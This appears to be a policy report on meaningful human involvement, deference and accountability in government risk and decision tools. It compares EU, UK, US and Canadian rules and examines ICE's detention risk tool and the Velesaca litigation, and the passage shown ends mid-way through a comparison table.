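These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the police, border and court uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Older systems may have longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing ones into line. Until then, Article 22 and Article 11 remain the main EU rules on whether a person has to be involved.

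### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit and then rewrote Article 22. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits solely automated decisions by default. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity. In other cases, the organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention.

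These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act requires anyone judging this to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets a government minister define meaningful involvement in regulations. The right to information about the logic behind a decision is now also limited to decisions the safeguards cover. If an official used software but was meaningfully involved in the decision, the person affected cannot use that right to find out how the software worked.

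Police have a parallel set of rules with an extra exception. A force can withhold the safeguards if, for example, applying them would prejudice an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

Sargeant and colleagues say the Act gives organisations an incentive to add a human, whether or not the human does anything useful. They consider software that shows an official every prediction and flags the uncertain ones in yellow. An official who sees the flag and then decides seems to be meaningfully involved. If the official keeps accepting the flagged predictions, they may be rubber-stamping them, but the organisation could still say that a person had decided and that the safeguards did not apply.

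They also consider software that hides its uncertain predictions, so the official must decide those cases alone. The software shows its confident predictions without any warning, and an official who routinely approves them may be leaving those decisions to the software. The office would then make some decisions with real human judgment and others with almost none, but could describe both by saying that "a person always decides".

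A useful definition would therefore depend on what the official can do in each type of case. Chatham House suggests asking about the official's expertise, what information they have besides the software's output, and whether they have the authority to reject it in practice as well as in law. An IPIC caseworker can reject any recommendation, but whether that authority is real would also depend on how many cases the caseworker has to clear in a day and what happens to those who reject many recommendations.

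### High-impact AI in the United States

Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, set the current rules for American federal agencies' use of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum officials usually call M-25-21. It reserves its main safeguards for "high-impact" AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that this category combines two from the Biden administration, one for AI that affects people's rights and one for AI that affects their safety.

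*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, by the law firm Wiley, quotes the guidance's definition of high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with legal, material, binding or significant effects on things like a person's rights. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum used the same "principal basis" wording. An agency with a high-impact tool must assess the tool's effects, train staff, let affected people appeal and give the public a way to comment, but the agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

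The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and the border agency, has used the definition to keep several tools out of the high-impact category. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but DHS reported that these tools were not, because it did not fully rely on their output when making decisions. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) examined these claims in the department's public inventory of AI systems. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, and wrote the piece as personal opinion.

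In the Dane County trial, commissioners who saw the PSA's recommendation mostly made the decisions they would have made without it. Her claim that an output always affects what an official does next, because the official cannot unsee it, is therefore too strong. Even when an output does influence an official, the influence may be too slight to make it a principal basis for the decision.

DHS's explanation has a simpler weakness. The memorandum refers to "a principal basis", so an output can count even if the official also has other important reasons. An agency can truthfully deny fully relying on a tool and still use it as a principal basis. If full reliance were the test, almost no tool with a human reviewer would be high-impact.

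Froude's best example is a set of surveillance towers on the border, made by Anduril. Software scans the camera images, assesses whether a moving object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. DHS says the AI "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

She seems right about where officers go. It is less certain that sending them is itself an action with a significant effect, since any arrest also depends on what they find. But the alerts, like the order of cases in IPIC, determine whom an official looks at.

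The memorandum also applies only to AI, which it defines as machine learning or "other forms of artificial intelligence". ICE's Risk Classification Assessment may fall outside this definition because it uses points and rules that staff wrote by hand. Yet a 2017 change to those rules cut releases from immigration detention by about half.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. A federal department answers a questionnaire about a planned system and receives an impact level. The levels range from I, for decisions with little or no impact that is brief and easy to reverse, to IV, for decisions with very high, irreversible impact. Duties such as outside review and explanation increase with the level.

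Software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The visa triage system is at Level II, so it can approve an applicant's eligibility by itself. Human involvement can excuse a department from duties under Article 22, but at Levels III and IV the department must provide an official and still meet its other duties.

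This seems a better arrangement, but it shifts the argument to which level a system should be given. The department fills in the questionnaire about its own system and can get a lower level by describing a long delay as reversible. The directive also does not bind courts or city police forces.

### Green's argument against human oversight

Most of these rules assume that a person can catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green, who had tested how people use risk assessments in his 2019 experiments with Chen, challenges that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which he revised in 2022. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions by software alone, some emphasise that officials may override it, and some require their oversight to be meaningful. His argument has five steps:

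1. Governments know that algorithms can be inaccurate or unfair, and they permit them on condition that a person oversees them.
2. This condition protects people only if overseers can tell good outputs from bad ones and act on the difference.
3. Research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. They follow wrong advice and override good advice, sometimes because of their own biases, and explanations and training have not consistently helped.
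4. The condition therefore does not provide the protection that was supposed to justify using the algorithm.
5. It also does harm, because it makes a flawed tool look safe and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

Green concludes that governments should stop relying on human oversight as their main protection against bad algorithms.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which has stronger support from experiments than from courts. Dane County's commissioners ordered less unnecessary cash bail than the PSA's recommendations would have produced, so officials can improve on a tool, at least when they have other information about the case. But Green needs to show only that people are unreliable overseers, and one county where they did fairly well doesn't make it safe to assume that human oversight works in general.

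DHS's inventory supports the fifth step. The department cited human review as a reason its tools did not need the safeguards, but the inventory contains no evidence that the reviewers catch mistakes.

Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. For example, if it says officers will correct wrong scores, it should test whether they do. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it won approval.

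This puts the burden of proof on the body that can run the tests. But it would be slow and expensive, and a small police force could not run its own trial for every product it buys. The public could review little if an agency kept the details secret, as the Home Office did with IPIC. Any approval would also have to lapse when an agency changes what the tool can recommend. ICE's tool could recommend release when the agency adopted it, but staff removed that option more than four years later.

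### The case for discretion

People whose circumstances don't fit the rules have the most to lose if officials cannot depart from a tool. Maria, the invented defendant who moved four times to escape a violent partner, gets points for unreliability because of those moves. A bail formula's designers cannot foresee every case like hers, but a judge who hears why she moved can ignore the points. If governments responded to evidence about deference by taking the decision away from people, Maria would lose her best chance of a correct outcome.

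Green accepts that discretion has this value, and the study of 62 bail judges, some of whom beat the algorithm, gives this view some support. Discretion can also hurt people like Maria. Another judge might see her four addresses, decide that she is unstable, and reject a low score. Sargeant and colleagues describe the same problem in sentencing, where a judge may override a prediction because of information the software lacks or because of a stereotype.

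This is a good argument for letting officials decide, but it does not explain why the agency should owe Maria less when they do. She needs to know that her moves added points before she can tell the judge why she moved. Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly wrote in the Council of Europe study that many risks of discrimination are much the same in fully and partly automated decisions.

In some countries, the law limits how public bodies use decision-support tools even when an official makes the final decision. According to Kastanas and Pavlidis, French administrative law requires public bodies to tell people how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it used and what its parameters were, even if an official made the decision. In 2020, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, although people investigated the cases it flagged. Chatham House notes that the court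 found SyRI violated the right to privacy even though the system did not make a final automated decision.

Lawmakers would still need a threshold, because a duty that covered all helpful software would include a spreadsheet a clerk uses to sort applications by date. Canada looks at what could happen to the person. This test is easier to apply than one based on how strongly an official relied on a score, because a department can estimate the harm from a wrong refusal before it installs the software, but can't know how much its officers will defer to the software until it has watched them use it.

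## Who answers for a wrong decision

Rules on human involvement determine who must take part in a decision, but they do much less to settle who must defend it if it turns out to be wrong. A signature identifies an official, but that official may have had little influence over the tool, and there may be nobody with the power to question them.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is narrower than the word's frequent use as a general term for good government. The actor, which can be an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

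Bovens requires only that consequences are possible; without them, the actor is merely supplying information. The consequences need not be punishments. An ombudsman often cannot fine anyone but may still get a complaint put right, and having to explain a failure on television can be unpleasant enough to matter.

Transparency alone therefore isn't accountability. Prisoners can learn from California's register that the state uses COMPAS, but this doesn't let them make anyone justify a score. Bovens also distinguishes accountability, which looks back at what an actor did, from consultation beforehand. Even if the public approved a tool before an agency used it, as Green proposes, somebody would still have to answer later for how the agency used it.

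Accountability also depends on what the actor has to explain. In the freedom of information dispute over IPIC, the Home Office had to justify its redactions to the Information Commissioner, who questioned the department and ruled on the redactions. This made the department accountable for keeping parts of the manuals secret, but not for how the tool selects people.

Moral responsibility, by contrast, concerns whether someone deserves blame, which normally depends on what they knew and what they could control. Legal liability means that the law can make someone pay compensation or accept a penalty, sometimes without any personal fault. In *Ewert*, Canada's prison service had to defend its psychological tests in court and lost. The service was accountable, but the ruling did not depend on whether any official deserved blame, and Ewert received a declaration rather than money.

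### One detention, four decision-makers

Suppose an immigration ministry buys a risk tool from a company. The tool adds points for a recent change of address, and the ministry decides that it should recommend detention for anyone with a medium score. Amir, an applicant, has just moved in with his sister, and the tool recommends detaining him. An officer phones the sister and thinks Amir will attend his hearing, but she accepts the recommendation because rejecting it would mean writing a justification that her supervisor would probably dismiss. The supervisor signs. Six weeks later a judge releases Amir, who has never missed an appointment.

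| | What they could have known | What they could have done | Who can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | How weakly a recent move predicts missed hearings | Change the points or warn the ministry | The ministry, under the contract |
| Ministry | How often people with Amir's score attend | Change the rule for medium scores | Courts, parliament, auditors and regulators |
| Supervisor | What was in the file, but not the officer's doubts | Release Amir | The ministry, as employer |
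| Officer | That Amir had a stable home | Recommend release and give reasons | The ministry, as employer |

The officer had the most important fact about Amir, while the company and the ministry could have learned that the points were a poor guide for people like him. The supervisor had the power to release him but knew the least. Each has a partly true excuse. The company never made a decision about Amir, the ministry never met him, the supervisor relied on the officer, and the officer expected the supervisor to overrule her.

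### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson argued for judging each official by what they contributed and what they knew, and he thought officials usually could not escape blame by pointing out that someone else would have done the same. By that standard the officer bears some responsibility for Amir's detention, even if her supervisor would have detained him anyway.

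Responsibility can be unclear even when no computer is involved. Bovens describes how an organisation's conduct can result from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", because staff inherit rules they did not write and leave before their own rules take effect. ICE's tool, which staff rewrote repeatedly and no office oversaw after January 2017, fits that description well.

Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to a decision. It can hold to account the organisation, the person at the top, any member on behalf of the others, or each person for their own contribution. He considers the last the fairest, because a statistician who processes figures has not done the same thing as a director who orders a fraud. But it requires the forum to reconstruct who did what. In Amir's case, the officer's doubts never entered the file, so an inquiry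 that relied on the records would conclude that the officer agreed with the software.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a stronger claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004) about machines that keep learning after their makers release them. He argued that if neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, neither has enough control to deserve blame for it. Unlike the problem of many hands, where responsibility is spread among several people, a responsibility gap leaves nobody who could fairly be held responsible.

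That argument does not fit Amir's case, since the company could have tested the points and the ministry could have changed the rule. It also does not fit most of the tools compared here, because COMPAS, the PSA, VioGén, IPIC and ICE's tool apply weights or rules that people chose and could have checked. Even with face recognition, where nobody can fully explain a particular match, police can know in advance that searching a very large database will return innocent people, so not knowing which ones is a weak excuse for failing to prepare for the errors.

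Matthias's argument would apply better to a tool that changed its own criteria during use. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled out such tools for screening airline passengers. An agency that used one would still have chosen a tool it could not predict, and people could reasonably blame it for that choice. The responsibility gap may therefore be smaller than Matthias suggests, even for the machines he had in mind.

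### The official who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can shield an automated system by taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. This can happen even when everyone agrees on whom to blame. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

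The officer in Amir's case is an obvious person to hold responsible. If a newspaper reported his detention, the ministry could truthfully say that its software only made a recommendation and that an officer accepted it. Retraining or disciplining her would look like a response, but it would leave the points and the rule unchanged.

The wrongful arrest of Angela Lipps partly fits this pattern. By the police chief's account, Fargo's detectives misunderstood which pictures the software had searched, but the city had given them no written policy or in-house training on face recognition. Even so, a detective could have looked for Lipps's bank records before seeking a warrant, so he had some real control over the decision. People with such control can still receive more than their share of the blame.

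Some officials also receive less blame than Elish's idea implies. An ICE officer who wrongly detains someone may never hear about it again, so the crumple zone seems more likely to apply when a release goes wrong.

### The argument that there is no gap

A public lawyer might find all three diagnoses unnecessary. When parliament gives a ministry the power to detain people, the ministry remains answerable for every detention, no matter who supplied the software or which employee signed the form. Amir can sue the ministry without working out whether the company or the officer made the decisive mistake. A court can declare the detention unlawful without deciding whether anyone deserves moral blame.

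Bovens partly supports this view. He notes that courts and regulators often hold an organisation to account as a single actor because they then don't have to identify individuals. He also considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, since judges apply detailed standards. In *Bridges*, for example, the police could not pass their equality duty on to a vendor that kept its training data secret.

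On this view, the problems are familiar failures of enforcement. People do not know they have a claim, cases take years, courts defer to officials, and agencies ignore rulings. Governments can address these failures with deadlines, legal aid and penalties, and a new theory of responsibility for machines would add little.

This seems right about who must answer in law, but less convincing about whether the body in court can fix the problem. The person who controls the tool may work in a different office from the person whose decisions a judge is examining, and an order addressed to one may not bind the other. Penalties are also limited. Bovens wrote in 2007 that most European countries give public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution, and listed only Norway, Denmark and Ireland as accepting criminal liability for both central and local government. Even where a public body can be fined,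 the fine would come out of public money.

We can test the argument by looking at what happened when people did bring an agency before a forum. The outcomes below differ a good deal, although it was clear in each dispute which agency had to answer.

| Dispute | Forum | Result | Remedy for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK visa streaming tool, 2020 | High Court | Home Office withdrew the tool before judgment | None from the withdrawal itself |
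| UK GPS tagging pilot, 2022–24 | ICO | Enforcement notice and warning | No compensation |
| IPIC and the tagging-review tool, since 2025 | ICO | No known decision | None so far |
| ICE detention in New York, 2020–25 | Federal court | Injunction, settlement and finding of breach | New custody decisions for some detainees |

### A tool withdrawn before judgment

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, challenged the Home Office's visa streaming tool with the support of Foxglove, a legal campaign group. They argued that the tool discriminated unlawfully because an applicant's nationality helped determine whether the application was marked green, amber or red. In August 2020, before the court had ruled, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process, but it did not accept that the tool was unlawful.

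For future applicants this was a quick and fairly complete success, and the court did not have to impose anything. This fits Bovens's point about accountability that actors often change course because they expect a forum to judge them badly.

But after withdrawing the tool, the Home Office gave no further explanation of it, and no judge decided whether using nationality in this way was lawful or how far a red rating had influenced the officers who refused people. The withdrawal did not give people refused after a red rating a new decision, and they might not have known the rating existed. The Home Office could also design another tool without a ruling on what had been wrong with this one.

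### Complaints to the British regulator

Privacy International has twice taken the Home Office's treatment of migrants to the ICO. The earlier dispute concerned a pilot scheme that put GPS ankle tags on up to 600 people who had arrived in the UK by unauthorised routes and were on immigration bail. The ICO began discussing the scheme with the Home Office in August 2022, after Privacy International raised concerns. In March 2024 the ICO (2024) issued an enforcement notice and a warning because the department had not sufficiently assessed the privacy risks.

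This was accountability in Bovens's sense, because the regulator questioned the department, found against it and used a formal power. But the process took about 19 months, a long time for someone wearing a tag. The ICO cannot award compensation, so anyone who wanted it would have had to sue.

The later complaint, filed on 18 August 2025, concerns IPIC and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommends whether people should stay electronically tagged. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* objects to the large-scale processing of migrants' data, including sensitive data with extra legal protection. It also argues that the tools appear to make automated decisions without adequate human review.

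According to Computer Weekly, the submission claims that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. No outsider appears to know how often caseworkers reject a recommendation, but the ICO could ask the Home Office if it examined the claim.

The two sides still disagree about what IPIC affects. Wilson Solicitors, a law firm that provided evidence for the complaint, says IPIC's recommendations help inform decisions on whether to detain people, remove them from the country or offer them voluntary return. They can also lead to referrals to other governments, which may then restrict someone's access to services and benefits. The Home Office has maintained that IPIC only suggests which case to take up next. A regulator that can see the unredacted system is much better placed to resolve this than a campaign group or a detainee.

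Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* also depends on evidence that took others a long time to get. Its annexes include a redacted impact assessment and separate manuals for managers and caseworkers. The group says it relied partly on documents that other organisations had obtained and on evidence from migrants' lawyers. Someone who only suspected that software had selected their case could not easily gather this evidence.

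The ICO does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. It seems willing to act against the Home Office, as it did over the tagging pilot, but that case concerned an inadequate risk assessment. To decide whether human review is adequate, the ICO would have to judge how caseworkers actually make decisions, which is harder to establish from documents.

### The lawsuit over ICE's New York office

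The longest test of accountability for one of these tools began on 28 February 2020, when Jose Velesaca, an Ecuadorian man whom ICE had detained in New York, filed a class action. Abraham Uzategui Navarro, from Peru, joined the case in March. They argued that ICE's New York office had adopted a secret policy of detaining almost everyone it arrested, although federal law requires officers to consider each person individually. They said the policy began around the time ICE stopped its risk tool from recommending release, in mid-2017.

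ICE denied that any such policy existed. Its lawyers argued that a supervisor made the final decision after using the tool, which they called "the hallmark of a discretionary, individualized decision". The argument mattered because federal law prevents courts from reviewing ICE's discretionary decisions to detain particular people, so a judge could do very little if each detention was one supervisor's judgment.

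This is a variation on Elish's crumple zone. ICE pointed to its staff as the real decision-makers, but none of them had to take the blame, because the law protected their individual decisions from review. Naming a human decision-maker helped shield both the agency and its staff.

In *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), Judge Alvin Hellerstein got around this by looking at thousands of decisions together. He relied on ICE's own data, which Hausman, then a doctoral student, had analysed for the plaintiffs. Up to 5 June 2017, the New York office released about 16% of people and set a bond for another 13%. From then until September 2019, it released under 2% and almost never set a bond.

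The change was just as sharp for people whom the tool rated as low risk on both scales. The office detained 53% of them without bond before June 2017 and more than 96% afterwards. They made up a small part of the total, with 874 cases before the change and 322 after, but their detention is the hardest to explain by danger or flight risk.

ICE responded that the tool was sending more cases to supervisors and that staff were departing from its recommendations more often, which might suggest that people were using their own judgment. Hellerstein replied that neither change would explain why releases had collapsed. ICE also pointed out that 2,108 of the 2,477 people its New York office arrested in 2019 had a criminal conviction or pending charge. But it did not claim that this share had risen sharply in 2017, and the evidence showed more arrests of people with no criminal background.

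On 31 March 2020 Hellerstein ordered the New York office to stop applying any release practice stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017. This was a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues, so he had found only that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed. The agency had denied having such a policy, but he used its own records to reach that finding.

### What the detainees received

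The injunction did not cover anyone who had already had a bond hearing before an immigration judge. Both named plaintiffs had had one by the time Hellerstein published his full opinion in May. An immigration judge had refused Velesaca bond on 4 March because of his history of drink-driving, so a careful officer might have detained him too. The case could continue for other detainees because the problem kept recurring.

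On 15 May Hellerstein gave ICE three weeks to make new decisions about everyone who had been in detention on 10 April without such a hearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, he also required weekly progress reports. His order was the closest the case came to an individual remedy. ICE filed at least some of the reports under seal, so it is hard to know how many people were released.

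It is also doubtful that ICE made the new decisions differently. In December 2020 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the court to enforce the injunction. They said an ICE official had testified that the New York office had not changed any substantive policy or practice to comply. The office was still using the 2017 version of the tool, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, which gives the lawyers' side of the dispute.

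The parties settled in March 2022. ICE admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay $75,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal costs, but the settlement provided no money for people ICE had detained. For three years, officers in New York had to fill in a worksheet for each covered person, consider that person's ability to pay when setting a bond, and attend training. ICE also had to give the plaintiffs' lawyers the worksheets every month.

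The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) required ICE to give the lawyers quarterly figures on each person's risk scores, the tool's recommendation, whether the officer and the supervisor agreed with it, and the final decision. These data, better than most researchers ever see, let the lawyers distinguish an officer's dissent from a supervisor's override. The settlement made ICE more accountable to the court, but a protective order restricted what the lawyers could share, so ICE did not become much more transparent to the public.

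ICE had removed the tool's ability to recommend release, and the settlement did not restore it. Instead, it required ICE to tell its New York officers that release and bond were always available and that the tool "is not the final decisionmaker". *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022), published by the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation that represented the plaintiffs with the NYCLU, announced that ICE was abandoning its no-release policy.

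Newsday reported that only 0.8% of cases between March 2022 and February 2025 led to release, and another 0.4% to a bond. Joe Biden was president for most of that time, so a change of administration did not restore the earlier practice either. The plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that between January 2024 and February 2025 the office had released one person and offered no one bond, according to a summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

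There was no comparison group that went without the reminder, so these figures cannot show its exact effect. The mix of people ICE arrested may also have changed over the eight years. But officers in New York received training and a written instruction that they could disregard the tool, and the office still released almost nobody. If staff or their managers wanted to detain people, telling them they had discretion would probably not change much.

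In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE had violated the settlement, finding that the New York office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way". According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, ICE had to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the monitoring would last one extra day for every day that ICE failed to comply. The settlement already said that time spent in serious breach would not count towards the three years, so ICE's penalty largely consisted of obligations it had accepted in 2022.

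This outcome supports the view that enforcement was the main problem. ICE was clearly responsible for the software and had to explain itself to a court with real powers. A judge rejected its explanation and issued orders, but five years later the office was releasing a smaller share of people than when the case began.

But the case also shows that finding an agency that must answer is not enough. The injunction was addressed to the director of the New York office, while ICE used the same tool across the country and had changed it nationally. The settlement applied mainly to New York and explicitly left ICE free to alter the tool. The New York office had to change its decisions, but another part of ICE controlled the tool's recommendations, which is an example of the problem of many hands.

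Detainees covered by the settlement could ask the court to enforce it, and the worksheet in their case could serve as evidence that the office was breaking its promises. But they could not use the settlement to challenge the officer's decision to detain them, and still had to wait for an immigration judge to hear that challenge, often for weeks or months. Hellerstein had observed in 2020 that such a hearing does not remedy the time a person has already spent in detention.

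## Whether the three problems cause one another

ICE disclosed little about its risk tool until people sued for records, its officers almost never rejected a recommendation to detain, and five years of litigation did not bring releases back. Critics of government software often describe such a combination as a loop in which each problem produces the next:

1. Officials who cannot examine a tool defer to it.
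2. When officials defer, the person who signs the decision is responsible for it only on paper.
3. An agency that does not answer for its errors has no reason to disclose how its tool works, so the tool stays opaque.

If the three problems cause one another, easing one should ease the others. For example, a government that published its tools' formulas could expect officials to defer less to the tools. If the problems only tend to occur together, it would have to tackle each one separately. The evidence for this causal loop is uneven. Researchers have run many experiments on whether understanding a tool reduces deference, but the evidence for the other two links is mostly case studies and inference.

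### Do explanations reduce deference?

If officials defer to a tool because they cannot see how it works, explaining its output should help them reject its mistakes. Researchers often measure "appropriate reliance", which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation can raise this measure by leading people to follow correct advice more often, even if they catch no more errors.

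In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice either as one combined recommendation or broken down by type of data, with or without a written explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the combined advice and 3.8 with the broken-down advice. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain therefore seems to have come from people following good advice more often.

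Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, ran a similar test on policing. They recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience, and showed them a mock system that suggested where to send patrols. In each of eight rounds, participants picked a place on a map, saw the system's choice and then made a final decision. Some saw only the system's choice, while others also saw an explanation in text, pictures or both, which showed how confident the system was and how much each factor had counted.

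No kind of explanation helped either group tell when to trust the system. The retired officers chose the right place in about four rounds out of eight, and the others in about three. Officers who saw text and pictures together said they trusted the system more (61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the rest), but they did not make better decisions. With only 12 officers divided among four versions, even the difference in trust may be due to chance. Twelve of the other participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the system's answer.

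*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared the effect of an explanation with the effect of an officer's own opinion. The researchers gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios, such as a cash machine robbery, and asked at which of two places they would try to block the suspects' escape. A mock AI system recommended either the place that experienced officers would normally choose or the other one. In half of the conditions, it also gave a short reason, for example that robbers often flee by the motorway.

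| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against the usual police view | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice in line with the usual police view | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Selten and colleagues found that police officers trusted advice significantly more when it matched what police would normally think, while explaining the advice had no significant effect on trust. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it, although the study did not directly test whether explanations changed what officers did. This looks like selective adherence, and it suggests that an officer may accept an opaque output that confirms a hunch and reject a well-explained one that does not.

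Explanations can also increase deference. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people believed long, plausible-sounding explanations without checking whether they were accurate or logical. It proposes using explanations to stop people who distrust a system from ignoring its good advice.

These experiments seriously weaken the claim that opacity causes deference, but they do not refute it. Most of the explanations gave reasons for an output rather than facts that someone could check. In the patrol experiment, the researchers had decided in advance which places counted as correct, and participants may have had no way to spot a mistake from the explanation. A judge who reads "two missed hearings" on Daniel's report, however, can ask Daniel's lawyer whether that is true. An experiment with errors that participants could check in this way might well find that explanations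 help.

Other factors seem to affect deference more reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. ICE and the Home Office also make disagreement take extra effort when they ask officials to justify rejecting a tool's recommendation but not accepting it.

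People also seem to be more careful with decisions that resemble their own work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. The other four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Experiments on the public may therefore exaggerate how much a trained official would defer.

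Training may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point changed their answers about 6.5% of the time after seeing advice, compared with 11.4% for the general public. Their training on AI is one possible reason, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways, and changing an answer less often is an improvement only if the advice was wrong.

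### Does deference leave nobody responsible?

Deference plausibly leaves officials responsible in name only, because an official who only followed a score may have little to say when a court asks for reasons. But that official might still be able to defend the decision well, and one who ignored the score could be just as hard to hold to account.

Most of the direct evidence comes from welfare agencies. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, by Putri and Syahrina, reviews 21 case studies of automation in government. In Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit, and in automated social assistance in two Swedish municipalities, decisions rely on a chain of data from several organisations. Employers, landlords and tax authorities can supply information that determines a payment without thinking of themselves as decision-makers, so responsibility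 becomes harder to trace and to challenge.

This supports the idea that software can spread responsibility across organisations, but deference is not the cause. Even a very independent caseworker would struggle to say which organisation had supplied a wrong figure. Similarly, ICE staff rejected many of the tool's recommendations, yet the agency was still very hard to hold to account. Deference also does not necessarily let an agency avoid responsibility. In *Bridges*, the court held South Wales Police responsible for failing to test its face-recognition software, without first needing to decide how much its officers relied on the matches.

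Officials who defer to a tool may justify their decisions less well, but this is still an inference. Researchers could test it by asking two groups of officials to decide the same cases, one group with a tool and one without, and then defend their decisions to a reviewer who does not know which group they were in. If the officials who used the tool gave weaker reasons, that would support the inference.

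Weak accountability may also cause deference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. Officials who expect to have to justify a decision may check a tool's advice more carefully. But it matters which decisions they expect to defend. ICE's auditors, for example, examined only releases that went against the tool's advice.

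### Do agencies that escape blame keep secrets?

Two agencies disclosed more once an outside body could compel them to, which fits the claim that unaccountable agencies have no reason to disclose. The Home Office released its IPIC user guides on the day it answered a formal demand from the regulator. ICE began giving detailed figures to the New York plaintiffs' lawyers because a court-approved settlement required it to.

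That does not show why the agencies were secretive in the first place. An agency may withhold a formula because it fears people will game it, because a supplier owns it, or because nobody has asked for it. Disclosure does not always depend on outside pressure, either. The foundation that paid for the PSA had the tool's points published without a defendant or court forcing it to.

Accountability can even encourage secrecy, because an agency that might be blamed has more to lose from an embarrassing document. Spain's Interior Ministry refused to release the VioGén scores of women who were later killed, although newspapers were already questioning the system. It would probably have had less reason to refuse if nobody had cared about the scores. Disclosure seems to depend on whether the person or body asking can compel it, as regulators and judges often can and journalists usually cannot.

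Secrecy can prevent accountability even when no official defers to the software, and this more direct link has better support than any of the three steps in the loop. The judge in Kimberlee Williams's case, for example, could not question a face search that nobody had mentioned. Such secrecy would remain a problem even if every official used the software well.

All three problems can also have a common cause. An agency that wants to detain more people might remove the release recommendation, say little about the change and resist a lawsuit over it. ICE's conduct after 2017 is consistent with this. In such a case, publishing the formula or training officers would have limited effect, because the agency would still want to detain more people.

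### Eight tools compared

The ratings below are rough judgments. "High" means the problem is serious, and "unclear" means the public evidence does not allow a judgment.

| Tool | Opacity to the person affected | Deference | Lack of accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | High: the weights are secret, even from judges | Unclear: the judge in *Loomis* said it made no difference | Medium: courts hear appeals but cannot examine the formula |
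| PSA in Dane County | Low: the points are public | Low: it changed few decisions | Medium: the defence can respond at the hearing, but the designers are absent |
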